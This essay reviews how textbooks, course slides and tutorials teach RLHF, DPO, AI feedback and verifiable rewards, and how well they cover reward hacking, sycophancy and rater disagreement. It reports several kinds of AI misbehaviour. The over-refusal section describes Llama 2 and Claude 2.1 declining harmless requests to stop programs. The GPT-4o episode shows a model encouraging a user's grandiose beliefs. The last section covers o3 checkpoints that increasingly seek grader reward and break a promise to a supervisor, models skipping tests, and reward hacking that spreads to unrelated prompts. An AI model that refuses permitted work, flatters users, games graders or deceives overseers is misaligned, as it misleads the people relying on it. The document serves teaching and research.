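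Jurafsky and Martin point out that in traditional reinforcement learning the reward is an observable fact, such as winning a game, while a learned reward model is only a "noisy surrogate" for the true reward. But the chapter doesn't explain what happens when a model trains against a noisy score. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's random errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The errors tend to cancel out across the 16 answers, but the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average. Choosing the highest score favours answers with errors that raise their scores, and reinforcement learning does the same over many rounds. A student who reads only the word "noisy" could reasonably expect the errors to average out.

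The textbook also presents it purely as an advantage that people can have a preference even with "little or no expertise" in how the things they are comparing were made. A diner who cannot cook can say whether fried rice tastes good, but not whether it will make them ill tomorrow. Casper and colleagues list people's difficulty in judging hard tasks among the fundamental problems of RLHF, and in a study by Wen and colleagues, judges approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

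Jurafsky and Martin's chapter includes, without comment, an example that would have made a good exercise on this. A user has heard that garlic is a great natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make the user stink, and the rejected answer is more enthusiastic about garlic as an antibiotic. Neither answer mentions that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the rater could only choose between two answers that went along with the user's assumption.

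### What changed in August 2026

The newest official draft, released on 19 August 2026, covers post-training in chapter 8. In the release notes, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list a new introductory chapter, a merger of two chapters on how language models work, about half of a chapter on interpretability, and more exercises. They do not mention new sections on PPO or limitations, but they write in the new introduction that chapter 8 will cover PPO, so that section may now exist. The notes are brief, so they might also leave out an added page or two on limitations.

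The introduction itself is a clear improvement. Jurafsky and Martin again illustrate preference data with real examples, but this time they comment on a bad one. The question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer is that Americans call all processed food in a bottle a smoothie. Jurafsky and Martin tell students that this is false and that many preferred answers in such datasets "are not very good", though training on them seems to help as long as the rejected answers are worse.

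Jurafsky and Martin have also changed how they write about alignment. The 2025 chapter calls any model "aligned" once it has been through instruction tuning or preference training. The introduction still has a training stage called preference alignment, but it also describes alignment as a "very underspecified" goal. It asks whose needs and values should count and what happens when values conflict, and adds that current models have many harms that "we don't know how to mitigate". Students could apply those questions to the 60 raters and the 40, but the introduction does not connect the questions to the training data.

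The introduction now has a paragraph on sycophancy, which the 2025 sections on preferences never mention. The paragraph cites an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people less willing to accept responsibility for things they had done wrong. It also cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that models often agree with users' mistakes, but leaves out that those researchers traced part of the problem to raters' preferences. A page later, the introduction lists post-training as a way to reduce harms. It can do that, but a student would not learn from the introduction that it can also make sycophancy worse.

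The introduction includes an exercise on sycophancy, which none of the Stanford or Pittsburgh courses is known to have. Students ask a model a question, tell it confidently that its answer was wrong whether or not it was, and see whether it backs down. They then name the problem and design a way to measure how often it happens. A good design has to separate correct original answers from incorrect ones, because a model that drops a wrong answer when challenged is behaving well. According to the release notes, the authors used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to suggest exercises. The notes don't identify which ones, so this may be one of them.

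The new chapter is less helpful on reward hacking. Jurafsky and Martin teach Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is machine translation, where developers who tune a system to share as many words as possible with a human translation may end up with worse translations. Jurafsky and Martin don't add the one sentence needed to explain that a reward model is also a measure that has become a target.

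| Weakness | Preference sections, August 2025 | Introduction, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking and over-optimization | Not named; the reward model is a "noisy surrogate" | Mechanism explained through Goodhart's law, but only for evaluation metrics |
| Sycophancy | Not named | Named, practised in an exercise and presented as unsolved, but not traced to preference training |
| Rater disagreement | Not named; the formula turns it into a single score | Conflicts between values raised as an open question, but not traced to raters |

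Students in a course that follows the book's order will now learn about sycophancy and Goodhart's law seven chapters before they learn how preference training works. Unless chapter 8 covers both again, lecturers will have to remind students of them when the course reaches preference training.

### A second textbook's way of introducing RLHF

Tong Xiao and Jingbo Zhu, of Northeastern University in China and the company NiuTrans, released a free textbook, *Natural Language Processing* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025), in June 2025. The overview to its alignment chapter begins with the older meaning of "alignment" in this field, which was matching corresponding items, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation. The sense of making a model meet people's expectations came later.

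They say more plainly than Jurafsky and Martin do in their 2025 chapter that people's preferences are hard to collect. They write that human values are complex and hard to describe, that even people struggle to put into words what is ethically correct or culturally appropriate, and that it is "nearly impossible" to gather data that adequately represents human preferences. This difficulty is close to rater disagreement and partly explains it, though struggling to state one's values is different from having values that conflict with someone else's.

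Xiao and Zhu then use the difficulty to argue for RLHF. They say that a limited set of human examples cannot capture what people want, so developers should train a reward model that works like a human expert and guides the language model as a teacher guides a student. But the reward model also learns from a limited set of human judgements, often made by people who are not experts. Yang's slides similarly present comparisons as the solution to noisy ratings. Both present the problem as something RLHF deals with before students have had a chance to ask how much of it remains. The overview adds that such methods have been "particularly successful" at adapting models to the subtleties of human behaviour and social norms, which makes the problem sound closer to solved than the 2026 studies of sycophancy suggest.

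The overview comes before the book's full treatment of RLHF, so it reflects only the first impression students get. Xiao and Zhu's section on instruction tuning shows that they are willing to discuss a method's defects alongside the method. It covers the cost of good data, the computing power required and the danger of forgetting, along with ways to reduce each.

### Where students meet Jurafsky and Martin's chapter

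Many lecturers use the book, and some teach directly from its post-training chapter. O'Connor (2025) reproduced a page from the section on preferences in *Instructions and Alignment (II)*, slides for an advanced course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Yoder, at Pittsburgh, equates post-training with model alignment on a slide that credits Jurafsky and Martin and repeats almost word for word their description of a separate model that assesses how well an answer matches human preferences. That description fits RLHF but not DPO, which Jurafsky and Martin put under the same heading.

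Other courses adopt the whole book. The University of Padua's *Course syllabus* names the draft of 6 January 2026 as its textbook, and the University of Edinburgh's *ANLP* reading list takes most of its readings from the second edition and the August 2024 draft. Students in these courses may not read about preference learning, since the book also covers many other topics, from spelling correction to speech recognition.

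The Edinburgh list warns students that individual chapters on the official site "can change without warning", and asks them to use one fixed copy. This sensibly gives the whole class the same text, but a course can then go on using an old draft after Jurafsky and Martin have improved it. They rewrite their textbook about twice a year, whereas Kuhn described textbooks that authors rewrite after a revolution. What a student learns about the limits of RLHF can therefore depend on which copy the lecturer saved.

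## Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF

Jurafsky and Martin left their section on limitations empty, which is somewhat excusable because they have a whole field to cover. The same gap would be harder to excuse in a book devoted to RLHF. Nathan Lambert, who trained and released open language models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, began writing one in May 2024 and posted the drafts online for free. Manning published the finished book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in August 2026. Although Lambert has built a career on the method, he is blunter about its problems than the Stanford slides or either of the general textbooks.

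Lambert also openly tries to establish a canon. His website describes the book as "organized around the canonical RLHF recipe", meaning the three stages of InstructGPT. He explains in the 27 February 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) that he wrote it largely because "there were no canonical references" for important parts of the work. He wants readers to have the tools to "get jobs and start research projects", so he keeps to techniques, problems and trade-offs that have come up repeatedly. But he also warns that published results on RLHF are often noisy and hard to reproduce. Contrary to what Fleck would have expected of a handbook, he tells readers to consult several papers on each topic before believing any of them.

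### What Lambert admits

In chapter 14, Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward comes from a learned model. He applies Goodhart's law to reward models, whereas Jurafsky and Martin teach the law without making that connection. The symptoms he lists from early chatbots include stock phrases, hedging, constant apologies, sycophancy and refusals of harmless requests. He writes that researchers still don't know which training errors cause them.

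Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model does get better at earning reward, but "the metric itself was never quite right". The distinction is useful, but it hides the fact that the reward model can also fail to generalize. A reward model can be wrong because raters preferred the wrong answers, but also because it learned their preferences badly from limited data. Gao and colleagues favoured the second explanation for falling quality.

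Lambert's main illustration is an experiment that can detect only this second fault. In 2022 Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. But both halves came from the same human judgements. If the raters liked flattery, both reward models would learn to reward it, and a more flattering language model would score higher on both.

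Chapter 10 examines a more basic assumption, that a single number can represent what a person wants. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that it can if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two options and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The other two conditions are technical and concern gambles. Lambert covers the theorem too in *Lecture 8* of the free video course that accompanies the book. He tells students that RLHF relies on it to justify training a reward model, although "essentially none" of the conditions hold. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, and can be circular when the options are complicated.

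The theorem is also about one person, while RLHF combines the choices of many. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a group ranking and meet a few basic standards of fairness. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these choices will give all three answers the same score, just as it would if the raters had no preferences.

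This means developers lack the guarantee the theorem would have given them, though RLHF may still produce a useful assistant. Lambert reaches roughly the same conclusion when he says the field took over reinforcement learning's optimizers "without inheriting its guarantees".

In section 11.4, Lambert lists open questions about the raters: who they are, how many people it takes to represent a population, whether repetitive labelling changes what they prefer, and whether their disagreement is noise or a signal. In chapter 12, he gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. He means this as a comparison between the two sources, but a student who remembers it will probably think of disagreement as noise. The rule also fits badly with section 11.3, where he warns that human preference data is prone to many subtle biases, including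 sycophancy and a preference for long answers.

Lambert returns to sycophancy in section 14.3, which he presents as a prominent example of misalignment from current RLHF techniques. He describes how GPT-4o, after the April 2025 update, encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. He attributes this to preference data, which can give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to accuracy.

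Lambert's lecture on this chapter, *Lecture 9*, goes further, opening with the GPT-4o update and OpenAI's account of it. According to OpenAI, users' ratings outweighed the other rewards, offline tests looked good, and people in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm this before release.

In the written chapter, a few pages before the GPT-4o example, Lambert suggests that companies could improve their models by learning from users' behaviour, such as asking for another answer or closing the tab. He warns that reinforcement learning might exploit a more specific reward, but he doesn't mention that signals from users had already helped to produce the GPT-4o problem.

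### When the warnings arrived

The August 2024 draft of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* (Lambert, 2024) had headings for over-optimization and preference data but no text under them. These gaps are little evidence of what the finished book would leave out, because the chapters on instruction tuning, reward models and evaluation were also empty, and the introduction was still a template. The most complete chapter was on rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and training the model on those that the reward model scores highest.

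According to the changelog on his website, Lambert added the chapter on preferences in December 2024 and the first material on over-optimization in January 2025, the same month as the main reinforcement learning algorithms. He began the chapter on DPO that March. He therefore questioned the idea of a preference before he explained DPO, whereas Jurafsky and Martin wrote up DPO while their limitations section was still blank.

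The words "fundamental and unavoidable" appear in a web copy of Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* saved in January 2026, in the February version, and in the August 2026 text of the RLHF Book. The January copy mentions sycophancy in one sentence. By 27 February, ten months after the GPT-4o episode, Lambert had added the episode as an example and explained how preference data encourages such behaviour. The saved copy may have been out of date, so he could have made the change earlier.

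The tone became more confident between drafts, as Fleck would have predicted, but mainly in how Lambert describes the book. In February his abstract described it as "a gentle introduction", and he told readers it was not a comprehensive textbook. By July the website described it as "a comprehensive introduction", though the admissions in chapter 14 were as strong as before.

### From a limit to a setting

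Lambert writes that RLHF can never fully solve over-optimization, but soon adds that "many solutions exist to mitigate" it. He lists larger language models, different optimizers and ensembles of reward models. With an ensemble, several reward models score each answer, so a developer can discount an answer that only one of them rates highly. This helps with errors that individual reward models make, but not with any bias they have all learned from the same raters.

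Chapter 15 covers the KL penalty, which Lambert calls "the main lever in practice" in his lecture. The penalty can help manage over-optimization even if the problem has no cure. But the meaning of over-optimization shifts between chapters 14 and 15. In chapter 14 it includes wordy, confident and sycophantic answers. In chapter 15 Lambert writes that it "looks like models that output nonsensical text", with examples such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

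The KL penalty works much better against nonsense than against flattery, because the reference model almost never writes nonsense but may flatter people quite often. Suppose it flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and training raises this to 80% and changes nothing else. With β at 0.1, the average penalty is only about 0.08 points, so the added reward outweighs it if the reward model scores flattering answers more than about 0.14 points above the others. If the reference model instead writes a particular string of nonsense once in a billion answers, the nonsense would have to score about 2 points higher for the added reward to outweigh the penalty of raising its frequency to 80%. The developer could reduce the flattery by increasing β, but this would also hold back genuine improvements of the same size.

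In chapter 14, Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", which makes the penalty sound more effective than the evidence suggests. Gao and colleagues, whom he cites at the start of the same section, found no such benefit with their training settings. Lambert may have other results in mind, but he cites none. The sentence is still in the August version of the RLHF Book.

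Curating the data is the other main remedy. In section 11.3 Lambert writes that reducing subtle biases "is the difference between good or great preference data", which suggests that sycophancy is a matter of how carefully the data is prepared. Some of it probably is, and Casper and colleagues also classed raters' biases as tractable. But chapter 11 starts from the argument that developers need preference data because it is "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single reward function. This is strange, because developers then use the data to train a single reward function. Xiao and Zhu's overview has the same gap in its reasoning.

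All these remedies also need a way to tell when the answers have started to get worse. A developer can plot KL distance during training, but it only shows how far the model has moved, not whether its answers are worse. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not detect that its model had changed for the worse.

### Pages, slides and code

The February 2026 version has about 170 pages of chapters before the bibliography. These are the lengths of the most relevant ones:

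| Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|
| 6. Reinforcement learning algorithms | 34 |
| 11. Preference data | 13 |
| 8. DPO and similar methods | 11 |
| 15. Regularization, including the KL penalty | 9 |
| 14. Over-optimization | 7, including about 1 on misalignment |
| 10. The nature of preferences | 6 |

Page counts somewhat exaggerate the imbalance because algorithms need equations and code. Seven pages is also much more than one slide. But in chapter 11 Lambert writes more about buying data from vendors than about bias and the open questions combined. He introduces chapter 14, the fourth from last, under the heading "Practical Considerations", so a reader who stops after learning the training methods will not reach it.

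Such a reader will have seen Lambert's warning in chapter 1 that the reward is "at best a proxy objective" and that training is prone to over-optimization. By August he had added a jargon-free walkthrough of the canonical recipe to the same chapter. The walkthrough describes a reward model that scores any text "on how good it is". This explanation is easy to follow, but it presents an estimate of what raters preferred as a measure of quality.

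Lambert also treats over-optimization less mathematically than the methods. In the February version, equation 121 is in chapter 9 and equation 122 is in chapter 15, so the chapters on preferences and over-optimization have no numbered equations. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9 plan* (2026) leaves out Gao and colleagues' formulas because chapter 14 is "deliberately equation-free" on the subject. It also records a July 2026 decision to split the planned lecture into two videos, one on the narrative material and one on the mathematics of regularization. Gao and colleagues' simpler curve, *d*(α − β*d*), needs only school algebra and is easier than most of chapter 6. Without it, students can work through the mathematics of the regularization penalty but have only a verbal description of over-optimization.

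Lambert's lecture on over-optimization has 30 slides, and he uses a large part of it to defend RLHF against the charge that it only changes a model's style. *Lecture 4*, the second of two on reinforcement learning algorithms, has 74 slides.

Lambert would probably object to judging the book by page counts. In *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, a launch post for his newsletter Interconnects, he estimates that the book is "about 25% RL". He describes its second half as a tour of the many ways post-training can go wrong, and thinks this most distinguishes it from books that are just code exercises and equations. His description of the text is fair, but the practical material has a different emphasis.

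The book's code library has separate parts for reinforcement learning algorithms, reward models, and DPO and its variants, but none for over-optimization, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms. Interconnects mentions suggested exercises, one of which might cover over-optimization. The online text of chapter 14 has no exercises, and Manning's print edition has no known exercise on over-optimization. The printed chapter on preference data does keep the sections on bias and open questions.

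This matters because some readers learn mainly through the code. The UCLA ECE RLHF Reading Group meets for up to two hours a week. One member summarizes a chapter in about 20 minutes and raises a few questions, and the group spends the second half running or modifying code. The organizers stress that members should implement the core algorithms by hand. The group will have no ready-made program to run for chapter 14.

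A suitable exercise would need little new material, since Lambert already explains best-of-*n* sampling and his code trains reward models. Students could train two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, generate 64 answers to each prompt, pick the one that the first model scores highest, and measure how much of the gain in score remains when the second model scores the same answers. They could then add questions with known answers to catch mistakes that both models have learned from the raters.

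### "Too much RLHF"

In 2023 people often complained that a new chatbot had been through "too much RLHF", meaning it refused harmless requests. In one common test, a user asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2 refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 also refused to help a user stop Python programs.

In chapter 14, Lambert replies that it is "inaccurate to attribute the failure" to the training method. He puts more of the blame on the companies' guidelines for their training data, which set the balance between safety and helpfulness. He also points to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. In the lecture, he attributes the refusals largely to an overly cautious period when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with RLHF.

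Later history supports him. Companies kept using RLHF, yet these refusals became less common, so RLHF alone can't be enough to cause them. Lambert reports that the accepted remedy is to change the training data, which also fits his explanation.

But probably no company told its raters to prefer refusals when a user asked how to kill a Linux process. Raters may well have preferred refusals when a request was violent. The reward model could then have learned to treat the word "kill" as a sign of violence, and reinforcement learning would have strengthened the model's tendency to refuse requests containing it. In that case, the refusals would have started with the raters' preferences, and the training method would have extended them to harmless requests, which no one intended. Lambert himself lists over-refusal as a sign of over-optimization, shortly before he defends the method.

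His defence would also excuse RLHF for sycophancy. He traces sycophancy to preference data too, yet he presents it as misalignment that RLHF techniques promote. RLHF depends on preference data to define a good answer, so a fault in the data is hard to separate from a fault in the method. A fairer test would be to train one model with instruction tuning and another with RLHF, under the same safety guidelines, and compare how often they refuse harmless requests. Lambert cites XSTest, a benchmark that measures such refusals, but he cites no comparison of this kind. He explains convincingly why refusals were so common in 2023, but less convincingly why the models misread "kill".

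### The four questions

These answers cover the book as it stood in August 2026, together with its lectures and code.

| Weakness | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Practised? | Presented as unsolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking and over-optimization | Yes, in a chapter and a lecture | Yes, in words and graphs | No known exercise | Yes, as something RLHF "can never fully solve" |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Yes, briefly, through preference data that overvalues support and confidence | No known exercise | Partly, as a growing risk but also as a bias that careful data work can reduce |
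| Rater disagreement | Yes | Partly, through the difficulty of combining preferences | No known exercise | Yes, as an open question |

Lambert's book has no known exercise on any of the three weaknesses, but a lecturer could use the one on sycophancy in Jurafsky and Martin's new introductory textbook. Lambert's chapter 14 explains how preference data can cause sycophancy.

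## How lectures and tutorials teach the methods that followed RLHF

Most courses follow RLHF with some of its successors: DPO, AI feedback and training on verifiable rewards. They give a reason for using each one, so a student can easily conclude that every method fixes the one before. Whether it does depends on the kind of fault. Engineering faults make training slow, expensive or unstable, while faults in the goal make training produce the wrong thing even when it runs perfectly. If a reward model prefers the friendly but dangerous answer about leftover rice, a method that halves the cost of training still produces a model that gives the dangerous answer.

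Both kinds of fault appear in Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 tutorial whose first author is Nathan Lambert. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and publishes free software for training them. The tutorial warns that models still state falsehoods without expressing doubt, that human labels are expensive, and that annotators often disagree where there is no "ground truth". But its suggestions for future work mostly concern the reinforcement learning algorithm. One is to learn from a fixed set of data, which would avoid running the reward model on every new answer. DPO, published five months later, closely fitted that suggestion.

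### DPO: the same goal by a shorter route

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, complained that RLHF was "complex and often unstable". (This Sharma is Archit Sharma, who later lectured in Stanford's CS224R.) They started from the ideal policy for the RLHF objective, written π\* here. Rearranging its formula gives the score in terms of the policy, with *Z*(*x*) standing for the total that makes the probabilities add up to one:

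$$
r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)
$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and *Z*(*x*) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues put that gap into the formula and replaced π\* with the model in training. For a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss is

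$$
-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)
$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Developers can lower this loss with ordinary training, without reinforcement learning.

DPO is simpler to implement than RLHF but has the same goal. For the 100 raters who preferred a short answer to a detailed one by 60 to 40, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 is smallest when training multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 58, the same factor as under RLHF's ideal policy. DPO therefore serves the 40 raters who preferred the detailed answer no better than RLHF does.

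Rafailov and colleagues left over-optimization as an open question, which Rafailov and a different team studied the next year in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference model, much as Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. With a weak KL constraint, most models peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Models trained with IPO declined less, and the largest of them declined little or not at all.

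Their explanation differs from the usual one for RLHF. Suppose one rater prefers answer A about the rice, another prefers answer B, and nobody has judged a third answer, C. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other, so a model that splits its answers between A and B does as well on that loss as one that almost always gives C. Real training starts from a sensible model and doesn't have to end up there, but in a small artificial test all three methods did shift probability onto sequences missing from the data. A separate reward model would have scored C, though possibly badly.

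### What teachers say DPO fixed

In *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, the slides for a class in Georgia Tech's deep learning course, Park (2026) introduces DPO with the line "No reward model. No PPO. No RL. Just preference data." Park calls PPO complex and expensive and DPO "simple and fast", but acknowledges that DPO can't explore beyond its dataset and that its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts is harder to control.

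Mueller and Gao (2026) are more enthusiastic about DPO in *Post-training*, their slides for Boston University's language-processing course. They tell students that reinforcement learning is "very hard and slow!" and rank DPO above best-of-*n* sampling and PPO. The ranking comes from the original DPO paper, which used GPT-4 to judge summaries and dialogue and tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. The slides also say that PPO optimizes the reward model and the language model "alongside each other", and that DPO, unlike RLHF, leaves the reward model unchanged. Standard RLHF already freezes the reward model before PPO begins, so DPO doesn't have this advantage.

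Just before covering DPO and a few slides on DeepSeek, Mueller and Gao warn that much of the reward improvement under RLHF comes from longer answers, which aren't always better. DPO has the same problem. The over-optimization study cites earlier work in which DPO-trained models kept writing longer answers after their quality had stopped improving, and the study itself found that correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality.

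*RLHF, Alignment* (Weichert, 2026) had to cover the whole subject in one class of a general introduction to AI at the University of Washington. It accurately presents DPO as the answer to the question "Can we simplify this process?" The slide also includes the line "Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fixes the reward model". A student skimming the slide could read "fixes" as "repairs", though the equation below makes clear that it means "defines by a set formula".

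The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to presenting DPO as a repair to RLHF. It introduces DPO as an alternative after noting that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a poor one can do great damage. DPO removes the separate reward model, but the reward it fits inside the language model can also be poor.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Tong Zhang derives DPO step by step for the DeepLearn 2026 school, then asks, "Do we need reward modeling?" Zhang answers that it still helps, because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Zhang cites an experiment that repeated DPO over several rounds, with a judge choosing the best and worst of the model's new answers each time. The final win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with a separate reward model as the judge and 11.1% with DPO's built-in reward. The gap is small and comes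 from one set-up, but it gives students a reason to think that RLHF's separate reward model is still useful.

### Weaknesses as settings

Hands-on tutorials have less room to discuss doubts. In a copy from November 2025, Hugging Face's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a lesson in its "smol course", opens by saying that DPO "revolutionizes preference alignment" with a simpler, more stable method. It also warns that a model can overfit to preferences and become repetitive, and advises lowering β if so. This advice is backwards, because in the formula above a high β keeps the model close to its reference. For the 60–40 raters, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the short answer by 2.25, while a β of 0.1 multiplies them by 58. A student who follows the advice will probably make the problem worse, at least if training runs long enough to approach the ideal policy.

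*DPO Trainer*, the reference guide for Hugging Face's training library, is more careful in places. It notes that DPO usually works by making rejected answers less likely instead of making preferred ones more likely, a detail that Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft gets wrong. But it reprints the DPO paper's abstract in full, including its description of DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", and omits the paper's open question about over-optimization, which appears in the discussion rather than the abstract.

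The guide then lists more than a dozen versions of the loss, including one for length bias, one for overfitting, and one, "robust", for noisy preferences. To use "robust", the developer enters the probability that a label has been flipped, which assumes that each pair has a correct label. A developer who treated the 40 dissenting raters as errors and entered 0.4 would train the model as if all 100 had chosen the short answer. This correction is reasonable for careless clicks, but when raters want different things, it discards the minority's preferences.

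The guide also gives developers a measure of how often the model's built-in reward ranks the preferred answer first. In the over-optimization study, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of what DPO models wrote, so students can't rely on a rise in accuracy to judge whether the answers are improving.

DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, covers DPO in *Basics of DPO*, a lesson in its short course on post-training. The instructor warns that DPO "can easily overfit to some shortcut", for example when preferred answers always contain certain words. The coding exercise that follows changes a model's identity. In the lesson's version, the preferred answer says "I'm Athene" and the rejected one says "I'm Llama". The preferred answers therefore always contain a particular word, but here the developer wants the model to learn that shortcut. The exercise would make a good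 lesson on goals if the instructor added that DPO would teach a false claim about rice in the same way.

### AI feedback: a cheaper judge

DPO still needs somebody to compare answers. Park describes human comparisons as a bottleneck because trained contractors spend minutes on each pair. AI feedback replaces the contractors with a language model. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI (2022), starts from a written list of principles and has two stages.

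In the first stage, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers. It might draft the friendly reply about the rice, read a principle against endangering the user, point out the toxin and write a safer reply. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better follows the principles. These choices are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

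Park also reports a 2023 Google study in which a large model received the same instructions as human labellers. The result was about as good as RLHF on summarization. That supports the claim about cost, but it doesn't show that AI feedback avoids RLHF's mistakes, because the study used RLHF as the standard of comparison.

The remaining weakness is easy to miss because the data looks better. When human raters split 60–40 between two answers, their labels record the disagreement. A single judge following fixed principles might pick the same answer every time, so the labels agree perfectly and the minority view is lost. Somebody also has to write the principles, which moves the argument over values to an earlier step. Careless errors by different people partly cancel out, but a single judge repeats its own errors however many labels it produces.

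Such biases are well enough known that the win rates in Zhang's table are "length-controlled", which corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Park tells students that a model used as a judge "reflects the judge model's own biases" and lists "circular bias risk" in the summary, though the slides give no measurements. *Basics of DPO* says only that the labeller can be a person or a model. Mueller and Gao say that model judges are increasingly common for evaluation, but they don't connect this with their ranking of DPO over PPO, which was based largely on GPT-4's judgments.

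### Verifiable rewards: a better goal, where one exists

Some tasks don't need a human rater. A program can check whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests, and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. This does repair a fault in the goal, because no rater can be flattered into accepting a wrong answer such as 7 × 8 = 54, and no learned score can misjudge it.

Teachers usually introduce the idea together with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, but the two are separate. Verifiable rewards change where the score comes from. GRPO changes how training uses it, and it works with a reward model too. PPO runs a second network, often as large as the language model, to predict how high a score to expect. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average instead. Hugging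 Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the formula for how strongly to reinforce answer *i*:

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}
$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a problem are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. The guide mentions this bias and the setting that turns it off.

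Teachers describe GRPO's advantages in engineering terms. Park says that PPO's second network doubles memory and compute. The paper that introduced GRPO, quoted in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, credits it with lower memory use and better mathematical reasoning. Park makes a stronger claim for verifiable rewards, contrasting the "noisy and inconsistent" signal of RLHF with a check that is "the ground truth".

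However, passing a check doesn't guarantee that an output is correct. For example, a program can pass its tests because the model found a way to skip them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader tendency than single tricks like this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward.

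A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a well-behaved one because both act alike whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed by fine-tuning copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in a second set the preferences were swapped. If the model's style follows the grader's preference both times, the model is writing to satisfy the grader.

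They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did. The model's choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

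| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before any of the invented documents, so the documents did not make an honest model lie. The 9% may be more worrying, since it suggests that the model's honesty depended on believing that honesty would score well. In a separate experiment on models trained to cheat at tests, the average pull towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

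Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the ones trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The study shows that reward-seeking grew during one large run, but it did not compare verifiable rewards with other kinds or show that automatic checks caused the growth. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 work led by MacDiarmid, in which training models on open reward hacking made them misbehave on unrelated prompts.

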